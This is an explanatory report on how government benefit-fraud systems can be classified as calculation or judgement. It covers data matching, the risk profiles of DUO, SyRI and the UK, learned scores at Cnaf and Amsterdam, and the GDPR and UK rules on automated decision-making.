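The auditor should follow a case in which nobody replies to the department's letter. Departments often say that they write to people before deciding, but Robodebt sent letters too. The department is treating the mismatch as proof if the program then issues a debt, and only as a reason to inquire if an official contacts the employer or closes the case for lack of evidence.

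For example, a claimant of the invented benefit reports an income of 1,500 and receives 400. The employer's payroll file shows 1,900, because it includes 400 in repaid travel expenses, which the Act does not count as income. If the program adopts the payroll figure, the award falls to 600 − 0.40 × 900 = 240. An official who called the employer would learn about the expenses and leave the award at 400.

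### What data matching can do lawfully

Benefit systems do overpay people, and comparing records is one of the few practical ways to find overpayments among millions of claims. According to Bridge Michigan, a state audit found that at least $3.9 billion of the $39 billion Michigan's unemployment agency paid out during the pandemic was improper, though improper payments aren't necessarily fraud. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended getting legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency and properly documenting every step, but it didn't call for an end to data matching.

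Even Robodebt led to some debts that were probably valid. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that the government assessed from payslips, bank statements and other information, not from averages. Their lawyers argued that these debts were tainted because people had provided the information in response to the scheme's letters. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial. He gave this view when approving a settlement, so it isn't a final ruling, but it supports the idea that a crude mismatch can lead to a lawful debt if the department then obtains the right evidence.

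Investigating each case takes time, which limits how many a department can handle. The older Australian programme reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt raised unlawful debts against an average of roughly 100,000 people a year. It could work at that scale largely because officials no longer had to establish each person's income.

A rule like Canada's would still cover a lawful matching system, even if every debt it produced was correct. If the department runs the award formula separately, it should enter an income figure only after confirming it for the right period with a payslip, an employer or an official.

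## Classifying fraud-risk indicators written by hand

Departments also use records to choose whom to check, often with a points table written by staff. For the invented benefit's fraud profile, staff decided which characteristics to count, how many points each earns, where to set the cut-off, and what happens to people who reach it, so the program only has to add up the points.

No law specifies how suspicious a new bank account is, so a hand-written profile differs from the benefit formula, even though it always gives the same claimant the same score and anyone with the table can work that score out. Even the cut-off may depend more on staffing than on suspicion. With a cut-off of 5, the program does not refer a self-employed claimant who has just moved house, because each of those indicators adds 2 points, for a total of 4. If the fraud team hires more investigators and lowers the cut-off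 to 4, the program refers that claimant, although the claim has not changed.

### How the Dutch student-grant agency scored students

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents. The difference was about €200 a month, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Some students claimed it without living at the address they had registered, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help find them. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the weights:

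risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for distance and age came from a table and ranged from 120, for a student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as their parents, to 5, for a student aged 25 or over who lived more than 50 km away. The adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on age discrepancies between DUO's records and the municipal register and on how long the student had lived away from home.

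A 20-year-old who lives 7 km from their parents gets 65 points for distance and age. If the adjustment is zero, the score depends on the type of education:

| Education | Calculation | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 × 65 | 78 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 × 65 | 71.5, rounded to 72 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 × 65 | 65 | High |
| University | 0.8 × 65 | 52 | Medium |

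The high-risk category started at a score of 60 and the very high-risk category at 80. A 20-year-old on the lowest vocational courses had to live more than 10 km from their parents to drop to medium risk. Yet a student can actually live away from home just 500 metres from their parents, whatever they study.

The indicators drew on the experience of DUO's investigators, according to DutchNews.nl. Investigators also treated living with a brother or an aunt as a possible sign of fraud, although the law allowed students in that situation the higher grant. Experience is a weak basis for a profile because investigators learn mostly about the people they choose to check. If they mainly visit vocational students who live near their parents, they will find most of their cases among those students.

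Staff chose students for investigation using the risk category and internal instructions, so the score alone did not determine who got a visit. Officials visited almost 27,000 students over the period and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud.

### What the studies of DUO found

The accountancy firm PwC investigated first and found that the checks had discriminated indirectly. Nobody had hard figures on students' migration background at that stage, and Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that research had relied on surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that examines government algorithms, then tested the profile using grouped data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, on where students and their parents were born. The minister told parliament that the bias appeared even more pronounced than previously thought.

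Holstege and colleagues later re-examined the profile with a tool that sorts people into groups without data on their origin, looking for groups that the profile labels high-risk unusually often or rarely. Among the 214,599 students who scored above zero in 2014, the tool found three groups, which the researchers then compared with the data from Statistics Netherlands.

| Typical members of the group | Students | Labelled high or very high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
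|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The profile did not include origin, but education and distance were partial proxies for it. The shares in the last column are estimates because the researchers had no data on individual students' origins.

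These figures count the students the profile flagged, whether or not they broke the rules. DUO had manual review results for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, about 1%. More than a third of the visits led to an accusation, but an accusation is not a proven breach, and without a random sample for comparison nobody can tell whether the profile did better than chance.

European law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An agency whose indicators produce an unequal result must therefore justify them. DUO's profile had no such justification, according to Holstege and colleagues. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024)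 also criticises the profile for raising vocational students' chances of being flagged.

Erasmus Magazine reports that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their scores were low. The risk category can't explain that difference, so staff choices later in the process probably added to the bias. An auditor who examined only the points table would miss that added bias.

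Hofland reports in *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* that the minister banned the profile and allowed DUO to select students only by random sampling. Random checks catch fewer people per visit than checks based on a good profile, but they show how common misuse is among different groups of students. DUO would have needed that information to justify its points.

### SyRI and the secret indicators

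DUO's table was simple enough for an outsider to check once someone published it. The Dutch government refused to disclose the indicators in another system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), even to the court ruling on it. SyRI linked records from several public bodies to find possible benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including housing, debts, education and health insurance. If the system and a later analysis by officials marked someone as worth investigating, the ministry issued a "risk report" about that person.

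The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree in which each indicator earned points, rarer ones earned more, and only cases that reached a cut-off went forward. The Hague District Court found in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not verify this description, because the government had withheld the indicators and the model. The government argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew what it was looking for.

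That argument has some force, because a student who knew that distance counted could register a false address further away. But a department can keep indicators from the public and still show them to an independent reviewer. The court objected that the legislation provided neither insight into the indicators nor enough other safeguards to make up for the secrecy.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. It distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases, in which authorities had used limited data and objectively justified profiles. The SyRI legislation breached the right to private life because outsiders could not verify which facts indicated a risk, how the ministry had validated the model, or whether the model discriminated. The concern about discrimination was serious because the government had used SyRI only in what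 it called problem districts. Officials checked for false positives before issuing a report, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was also secret.

The court held that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but did not order the government to disclose the models. The government did not appeal, according to the case summary *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020) by ESCR-Net, an international human rights network.

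Unlike DUO's profile, SyRI had detailed legislation about the profiling itself. But that legislation defined an indicator only as information that makes a particular circumstance plausible, and left the ministry to decide what qualified. The few examples the government gave varied widely. One was a person who receives social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as part of a couple. Another was someone with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. The first at least compares two claims under benefit rules, though both could be correct if the schemes define a couple differently. The second relies entirely on someone's idea of how fraudsters behave. A department cannot cite a general power to use indicators as proof that the law specified either one.

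### A savings limit as an indicator

The UK's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025* is a harder case, because its indicators start from benefit law. The Act lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search for accounts that meet "eligibility indicators" and receive universal credit, pension credit, or employment and support allowance. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) gives savings above £16,000 as an example for universal credit, since claimants with more capital than that normally don't qualify. Another indicator might be a long period of spending abroad.

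The best argument for treating the indicator as a calculation is that the bank only compares a balance with £16,000, a figure set in Parliament's rules. DUO could not have made nearly as strong an argument, because capital affects entitlement to universal credit, whereas how far a student lived from their parents did not affect entitlement to the higher grant.

However, a bank balance is not the same as capital under benefit law. Suppose a claimant has £16,400 in the bank, including £1,900 in wages that arrived yesterday for the current month. Sullivan explains in *Benefits and banks*, written for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), that earnings count as capital only after the period they cover. The claimant therefore has £14,500 in capital and still qualifies, although capital above £6,000 reduces the award. Money held in trust for someone else, or compensation that the rules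 disregard, can also push a balance over the limit. The balance is therefore a proxy for capital, as average income was a proxy in Robodebt.

DWP can also choose a different threshold. Under the code, it may ask only about accounts that exceed £16,000 by a specific amount, or lower the threshold to check claimants with between £6,000 and £16,000. The bank would not report the claimant with £16,400 if DWP set the threshold at £18,000, but at £10,000 it would report the claimant even after the wages were spent on rent. The capital rules would be the same at either threshold. During an initial trial with a small number of banks, DWP may refine the indicators to find more incorrect payments and fewer false positives, which is sensible but also confirms that the department has a choice in setting them.

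The third step is to treat a match as grounds for an enquiry. The law doesn't require DWP to investigate everyone with a balance above £16,000. Under the code, a match doesn't imply wrongdoing, and staff decide whether to make further enquiries. Before DWP suspends a payment or changes an award because of a match, it must consider all the relevant information it holds, such as savings the claimant has already declared.

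The savings indicator is therefore a judgement, even at exactly £16,000, because DWP chose to use a bank balance as a sign of a possible incorrect payment. The judgement is modest and easy to explain. If regulations instead required DWP to review every claim linked to an account above £16,000, selecting claims would be a calculation, because the law would set both the indicator and its consequence. Deciding whether the person had too much capital might still require judgement.

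The UK scheme has more outside scrutiny than SyRI had. An independent reviewer must report each year on whether DWP has followed the law and the code and whether the power helps find incorrect payments. DWP must also assess whether each notice to a bank is necessary and proportionate. But the government doesn't intend to publish the exact indicators, according to Sullivan. The reviewer also will not assess the ordinary procedures DWP uses after a match, which largely determine what happens to a claimant whose balance was misleading.

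### Is selecting someone for a check a decision?

Departments sometimes argue that a fraud profile falls outside oversight rules because nobody loses a benefit by being checked. An official investigates, and only the official's findings can change the award, so an honest claimant should keep the same payment.

This is true of some checks. If an official sees a match, finds that the claimant has already declared the compensation behind it, and closes the case, the claimant may never know. DWP's code covers cases like this.

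Other checks seriously harm people before anyone reaches a conclusion. CPAG's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, warned that the power would lead to investigations of more families who had done nothing wrong, and to hardship and destitution when DWP suspends, wrongly reduces or ends a benefit because of an investigation. Sullivan writes that advisers regularly tell CPAG about long suspensions. Claimants cannot appeal against a suspension. They have to negotiate with DWP or seek judicial review, a court procedure that few people could manage without a lawyer. CPAG campaigns for claimants, and its case reports can't show how common these problems are, but they do show that a check can interrupt someone's income.

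The Hague court reached a similar conclusion about SyRI without evidence of lost benefits. It held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty followed. The ministry could keep the report for two years and share it with police and prosecutors on request, and the person might never find out.

Selection also affects who gets caught. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and 2% of each group break the rules. Investigators use a profile that selects 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, and within each group it is no better than chance at finding rule-breakers.

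| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rule-breakers found | 20 | 4 |
| Honest people checked | 980 | 196 |

Investigators find five times as many rule-breakers in the first group, although the groups are equally honest. Someone who looked only at that count might give the first group's characteristics even more points. The first group also has five times as many honest people who must let an official into their home or search for old bank statements. If investigators sometimes wrongly accuse honest people, most of those accused will be in the first group too.

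A referral may not be a "decision" under a particular statute, but rules like Canada's, which treat launching an investigation as an administrative decision, would still cover the risk profile. A department that argues its referrals aren't decisions should have to show what its checks involve, including how long they last and how often payments stop.

### Who chose the indicator?

For each indicator, an auditor should ask whether the law or the agency chose it. The auditor should ask the same about the points, the cut-off and the consequence, because an agency can take a number from the law and still decide what to do with it.

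| | Characteristic | Points or threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO's profile | Agency | Agency | Agency staff chose whom to investigate |
| SyRI | Ministry, from data categories listed in legislation | Ministry | Legislation provided for risk reports; public bodies decided whether to investigate |
| UK savings indicator | DWP, based on a capital rule in benefit law | DWP, which may use the legal limit or another figure | DWP staff decide whether to inquire |
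| Invented benefit's fraud profile | Fraud team | Fraud team | Fraud team sends the claim to an investigator |
| A regulation requiring a review of every award after 12 months | Law | Law | Law |

Only the last row describes a pure calculation. In the others, the agency decided what counts as suspicious or when suspicion should lead to a check, and the program applies that decision to everyone. Publishing a profile's points would make it easier to challenge, but the points would still reflect the agency's judgement.

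A purely random sample uses no indicators, so it involves no judgement about who looks suspicious. The auditor should still check who was eligible for the sample. If a department draws names at random but only from certain districts, the district is an indicator that someone at the department chose.

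## Classifying fraud-risk scores learned from data

A department can also let software set the points. It gives the software past cases, and the software calculates how often claimants with a new bank account turned out to be overpaid, so the fraud team no longer has to estimate how suspicious a new account is. The score still involves judgement, because no law fixes the points and officials choose what the software should predict and what score leads to a check. The department might argue otherwise, on the grounds that the points come from evidence and not from anyone's opinion, but that argument doesn't cover the choices officials make.

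### How software learns a score

Suppose the department replaces the invented benefit's points table with a learned score. It would go through five steps:

1. Officials choose the *target*, which is what the score should predict. It could be fraud, any overpayment, or only a large overpayment.
2. Staff collect past cases and give each one a *label*, such as "overpaid" or "correctly paid", usually from the result of an earlier investigation.
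3. Officials decide which characteristics, or *features*, the software may use.
4. The software finds the weights that best fit the labels.
5. Officials choose a cut-off and decide what happens to claims above it.

With one feature, the fourth step is arithmetic. Suppose the department has 1,000 past investigations. In 200 of them the claimant had recently changed bank account, and investigators found overpayments in 60 of those. In the other 800 they found 80. The odds of an overpayment are 60 to 140 (0.43) in the first group and 80 to 720 (0.11) in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 3.9, which is the weight for a new bank account. With many features, a standard method, logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together so that each reflects what its feature adds when the others stay the same.

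Errors in the labels lead to errors in the weight. If investigators looked less carefully at people who had kept their old accounts and missed half of the overpayments among them, the true figure for that group is 160 out of 800. The odds are then 0.25 and the weight should be 1.7. The software can't detect the error because the missed cases are labelled "correctly paid".

Whether a label is correct can also depend on what the model is meant to predict. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales à l'ère de son industrialisation* (2026), by the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes a benefits office that demanded more than €17,000 from a woman. The office classed her case as fraud because she had not declared regular help from relatives towards the costs of her disabled child. She didn't dispute the debt, but the forms had not made clear that she had to declare such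 help, so the ombudsman found that the office could not accuse her of leaving it out deliberately. Her case could properly be used to train a model that predicts overpayments, but it would be a mislabelled example for one that predicts fraud.

### Why a readable model is still learned

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types. *Hand-coded* systems are rule-based. A system is no longer hand-coded "once rules begin to be derived from data". Learned models are *glass-box* if experts can still inspect their rules and *black-box* if experts can't. The last two types are *general-purpose* systems, such as large language models, and *agentic* systems, which act on their own over many steps.

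One cited example of a glass-box system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, so auditors can read every weight and see what raises a family's score.

A supplier could print such a model as a one-page table and call it a set of rules. Anyone could then see that a new bank account multiplies the odds by 3.9, but they would find no legal reason for that figure. The figure comes from 1,000 particular investigations, and another 1,000 would produce a different figure. As with a hand-written profile, publishing the numbers doesn't turn the score into a calculation. Someone classifying a system who is unsure whether a table was learned from data can ask whether its numbers would change if the past cases had turned out differently.

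### What the cut-off decides

Suppose a department pays 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are overpaid. The table shows three possible cut-offs for the same score.

| Cut-off | Overpaid claimants flagged | Overpaid claimants missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 800 | 495 | 29% |
| Middle | 500 | 500 | 4,455 | 10% |
| Low | 800 | 200 | 14,850 | 5% |

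At the middle cut-off, the score wrongly flags 4.5% of the 99,000 people whose payments are correct. That is 4,455 people, about nine times the 500 overpaid claimants it correctly flags. The score is still far better than chance, since 4,955 random checks would find only about 50 overpayments. A department will usually quote this comparison with chance rather than the number of people wrongly flagged.

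Lowering the cut-off from high to middle finds 300 more overpayments but adds 3,960 needless checks, or about 13 for each overpayment. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds another 300, at about 35 needless checks each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much the overpayments cost, how intrusive the checks are and how many investigators there are. A benefits statute sets who qualifies and for how much, but not how many correctly paid people the department may investigate to find one who was overpaid, so whoever sets the cut-off makes that judgement.

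The share of correct flags also depends on how common overpayments are. If 18,000 of the 100,000 claimants were overpaid and the error rates were the same as at the middle cut-off, the score would flag 9,000 people correctly and 3,690 wrongly, so 71% of its flags would be correct. A supplier's accuracy figure from one group of claimants may therefore be useless for another. For the same reason, a score of 70% means a 70% chance of fraud only if the cases used to build the model resemble the claims it now scores.

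### France's family benefits score

Cnaf, France's national family benefits body, also oversees housing aid, the minimum income benefit and a benefit for low-paid workers. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one speaker distinguished the systems that have calculated benefits and taxes for sixty years from those that predict from past cases, and gave Cnaf's fraud-risk score as an example of the second kind.

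A new version of the score went into use in January 2026. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), it is a logistic regression that predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 in total over at least six months. The labels come from 12,000 files that Cnaf picked at random and checked, and 18% of them met that definition. Random selection is better than learning from past suspicions, because the choice of files doesn't depend on whom investigators used to distrust.

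The score combines two models. One, with 17 variables, covers the period before France began to fill in claimants' income declarations from payroll data. The other, with 11, covers the period since, and will be the only one in use from March 2027. These are some of its weights:

| Feature | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | None | 2.6 |
| A child over 19 in the household | None | 2.1 |
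| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | Less than €200 | 1.8 |
| Self-employed work in the past 24 months | None | 1.8 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | No income | 0.4 |
| A guardian who manages the file | None | 0.3 |

Suppose a household starts with an invented risk of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If it receives an in-work benefit of €300 a month and total benefits of €600 a month, its odds are multiplied by 2.6 × 1.8, or about 4.7, and its risk becomes 20%. If one of the adults is also self-employed, the risk becomes 31%. Nothing in the household's file suggests that it declared anything wrongly.

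Cnaf explains most of its choices, which makes them easy to find:

- It kept the €600 threshold from the previous version, from 2018. Benefits have risen with inflation since then, so the same figure now takes in more households.
- It targets only overpayments, although a quarter of the money that its checks put right is owed to claimants. Its reason is that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments.
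- It tested ages 18, 19 and 20 for the variable on older children. All three worked, and it took 19 because that had the strongest correlation with the target.
- It left out gender and address because no benefit rule could explain a link with overpayments. It also left out nationality, even though some benefit rules do depend on it.

All of these choices are judgements, though defensible ones, and the random labels and published weights are good practice. The 19 in this model looks just like the 18 in a benefits Act, but Cnaf chose it by comparing correlations.

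No fixed score triggers a check. Staff receive a list of files ranked by score and choose from it, also considering other information and, for visits, their travel route. The more checks they do, the further down the list they go. The score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, which Cnaf describes as under 1% of its total. But most of that total is automatic corrections from data exchanges, and the score accounted for 46% of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind. Investigators classed 7% of the cases checked because of the score as fraud.

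Cnaf uses a score mainly because it has too few staff to check everyone and wants each check to find more overpayments. Its figures support targeting checks in this way. Of the sampled households with more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, 42% met the target, so 1,000 checks among them would find about 420 large overpayments, compared with 180 from 1,000 random checks. Cnaf also plans to compare the score with random selection and with a simple rule that picks the households with the highest payments. The simple rule is the harder test, because a model that uses details of people's family and work would be hard to justify if the rule did nearly as well.

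### The challenge to Cnaf's score

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring on data protection and discrimination grounds. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and one of the claimants. The group argues that the score deliberately targets the most disadvantaged. It reports that the ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court, and that an internal 2025 Cnaf study found discriminatory effects.

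Cnaf accepts that the score selects poorer households more often than better-off ones, but says this is unavoidable because the benefits most prone to overpayment are means-tested. It adds that random selection would check more households with no income, which make fewer mistakes because they have less to declare. This explains well why income predicts overpayments. But as with DUO's profile, the method must also be necessary and appropriate, and the correlation between income and overpayments doesn't show whether more efficient checks justify the extra burden on poor households.

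The two sides are partly arguing about different models. La Quadrature du Net lists disability benefits among the factors that raise a score, but the 2026 version has no variable for them. Cnaf published that version on 15 January 2026. In a later court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained that a brief Cnaf submitted five days after the publication didn't mention it and still defended keeping the disputed version's code secret. If Cnaf can safely publish the new code, its case for hiding the old code is weaker. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

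Random checks remain the obvious alternative. In November 2025, a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean selecting at random or at least justifying any targeting very rigorously (Cnaf, 2025). Some members of the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment to require random selection unless there is information that may point to fraud. Such a law would settle most of the questions that Cnaf now decides itself.

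### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fair score for welfare applications and shared its code and results with journalists. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, saw a chance to make the benefits system more efficient and less biased, according to a feature republished by the Pulitzer Center.

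The model was meant to replicate the first screening, in which staff pass doubtful applications to an investigator. Investigators can then ask for bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The model was of a type designed to be readable. It used 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and referred any application that scored above 0.56.

The model's training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. A score of 0.56 therefore did not mean a 56% chance that a new application needed investigating.

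The first version gave these results, restated here for 1,000 people in each group:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 346 | 530 |
| People flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

Other nationals did worse on every row except the third, where a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. Each row is a recognised measure of fairness. As Lighthouse Reports explains, when groups differ in how many of their applications need investigating, closing the gap between them on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second row because it wanted needless investigations to fall evenly across groups. That was a reasonable value judgement, but the city could not have derived it from the data or welfare law.

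The city then reweighted the training cases by nationality until the gap nearly disappeared in tests. From June to August 2023 it used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found something barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

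Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could have corrected, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The pilot shows that a model can pass a careful fairness test and then behave differently on real applications, so a department should have to test live results as well. It doesn't show that caseworkers are fairer. Their screening had its own biases, and the city couldn't compare it with the model during the pilot because the model had replaced it.

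### Systems that revise their own criteria

Some learned systems update their weights as new results arrive. If investigators check mainly self-employed claimants, and so find most overpayments among them, the system can raise the weight for self-employment without any official deciding to.

In case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive under which authorities compare air passengers' booking data with "pre-determined criteria" to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention and review. It added that people might have no effective remedy if nobody could understand why a program had picked them out. The ruling interprets one directive and doesn't directly govern benefit checks, but a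 court could apply similar reasoning to another law that calls for criteria set in advance.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that let public bodies take more decisions by algorithm alone. It held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The ruling covers benefit decisions, but only those based solely on an algorithm.

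Cnaf avoids the problem by freezing its model for several years, so the results of its checks don't feed back into the weights. But a frozen model relies on increasingly old data. The previous version used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until the end of 2025, through reforms of both the in-work benefit and housing aid. A department can instead retrain its model periodically and have an official approve each new version. The official should see which weights changed and by how much, because someone who sees only an overall accuracy figure can't tell that the weight for self-employment has risen from 1.8 to 2.4.

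Freezing a model does not change the fact that its rules were learned from data. Both rulings concern how a system may change its own rules once it is in use, so a department can comply with them without showing that its score is a calculation.

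## Deciding whether a human official changes the answer

Whether software performs judgement is a separate question from whether a person makes the final decision. At Cnaf, for example, staff choose which households to check from a list ranked by score. Departments with scores like this often merge the two questions when they argue that their software doesn't make decisions. Parts of the invented benefit show how the answers to the two questions can combine.

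| | The program decides alone | An official makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| The program only calculates | It sets and pays an award of 400 | It shows an age of 17, and an official refuses the claim |
| The program performs judgement | It treats two flatmates as a couple and refuses the claim | It gives an investigator a fraud score |

Canada's directive covers the whole bottom row, because it applies to partial as well as full automation. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives special protection mainly to people subject to fully automated decisions, which are in the left-hand column. An investigator's involvement can therefore take the fraud score outside those protections while the directive still covers it. But if the investigator approves whatever the score suggests, the protections may still apply.

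### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies will usually need such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards. In the other two situations, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

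As worded, Article 22 depends on the decision's effect and whether an official takes part, not on whether the program weighs anything. It covers a program that refuses a 17-year-old under a fixed age rule, because the refusal has a legal effect and no official takes part. A learned fraud score involves far more judgement, but Article 22 may not apply if an official properly considers each case.

Because of the word "solely", organisations could try to avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities responded in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review.

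### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not reveal the weights it used. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

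The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. According to the law firm Michalsons' account of the ruling's operative part, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the court noted a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

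The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that a bank could not have told OQ how the score worked, because it didn't know. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty under these rules to explain.

Governments can create the same gap when one agency scores people and another acts on the score. Suppose a central fraud unit sends the benefits department 100 cases with high scores, and officials there stop payment in 97 of them. The court's reasoning suggests that the unit's score is the decision, although the ruling concerned credit scores and contracts, and the court set no percentage. If a second department stops payment in only 30 of 100 similar cases after reading the files, the score may only be evidence there. The fraud unit has to find out how each department uses its score to classify it, because the code alone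 doesn't show this.

In another case, C-203/22, the court ruled in 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim to the authority or court and can't just refuse to answer, as Idaho's lawyers did when asked about the budget spreadsheet.

Temporary measures can also count as decisions. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million. The violations included temporarily deactivating drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, with no human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case. Uber disputes part of the findings. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said such suspensions were usually brief and that it never deactivated those accounts permanently without human review.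 That reply doesn't address the suspension itself. A benefits department has a similar problem if it stops payments automatically when a score exceeds 70% and an investigator looks at the case a week later.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or economic situation.

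The new articles generally permit solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. If the invented benefit included a disability supplement, the department could fully automate that decision only if the claimant explicitly consented, or if the law required or authorised it and a substantial public interest condition also applied. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data is involved.

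The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside that category if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never opened the file. That would not be enough in a benefits department, because the general test requires a human to be involved.

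The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point when they can still change it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
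- take into account the data and factors behind the output.

The person should review every decision. A department whose staff spot-check 5% of 10,000 automated refusals still has 9,500 with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in a decision. The ICO also advises keeping a record of what the reviewer did.

This guidance was apparently still not final in early December 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and closed its consultation on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicted a final version that summer, followed in 2027 by a statutory code that courts would have to take into account. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still calls the guidance "forthcoming". The Act is already binding, and ministers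 can make regulations that settle which cases have meaningful human involvement.

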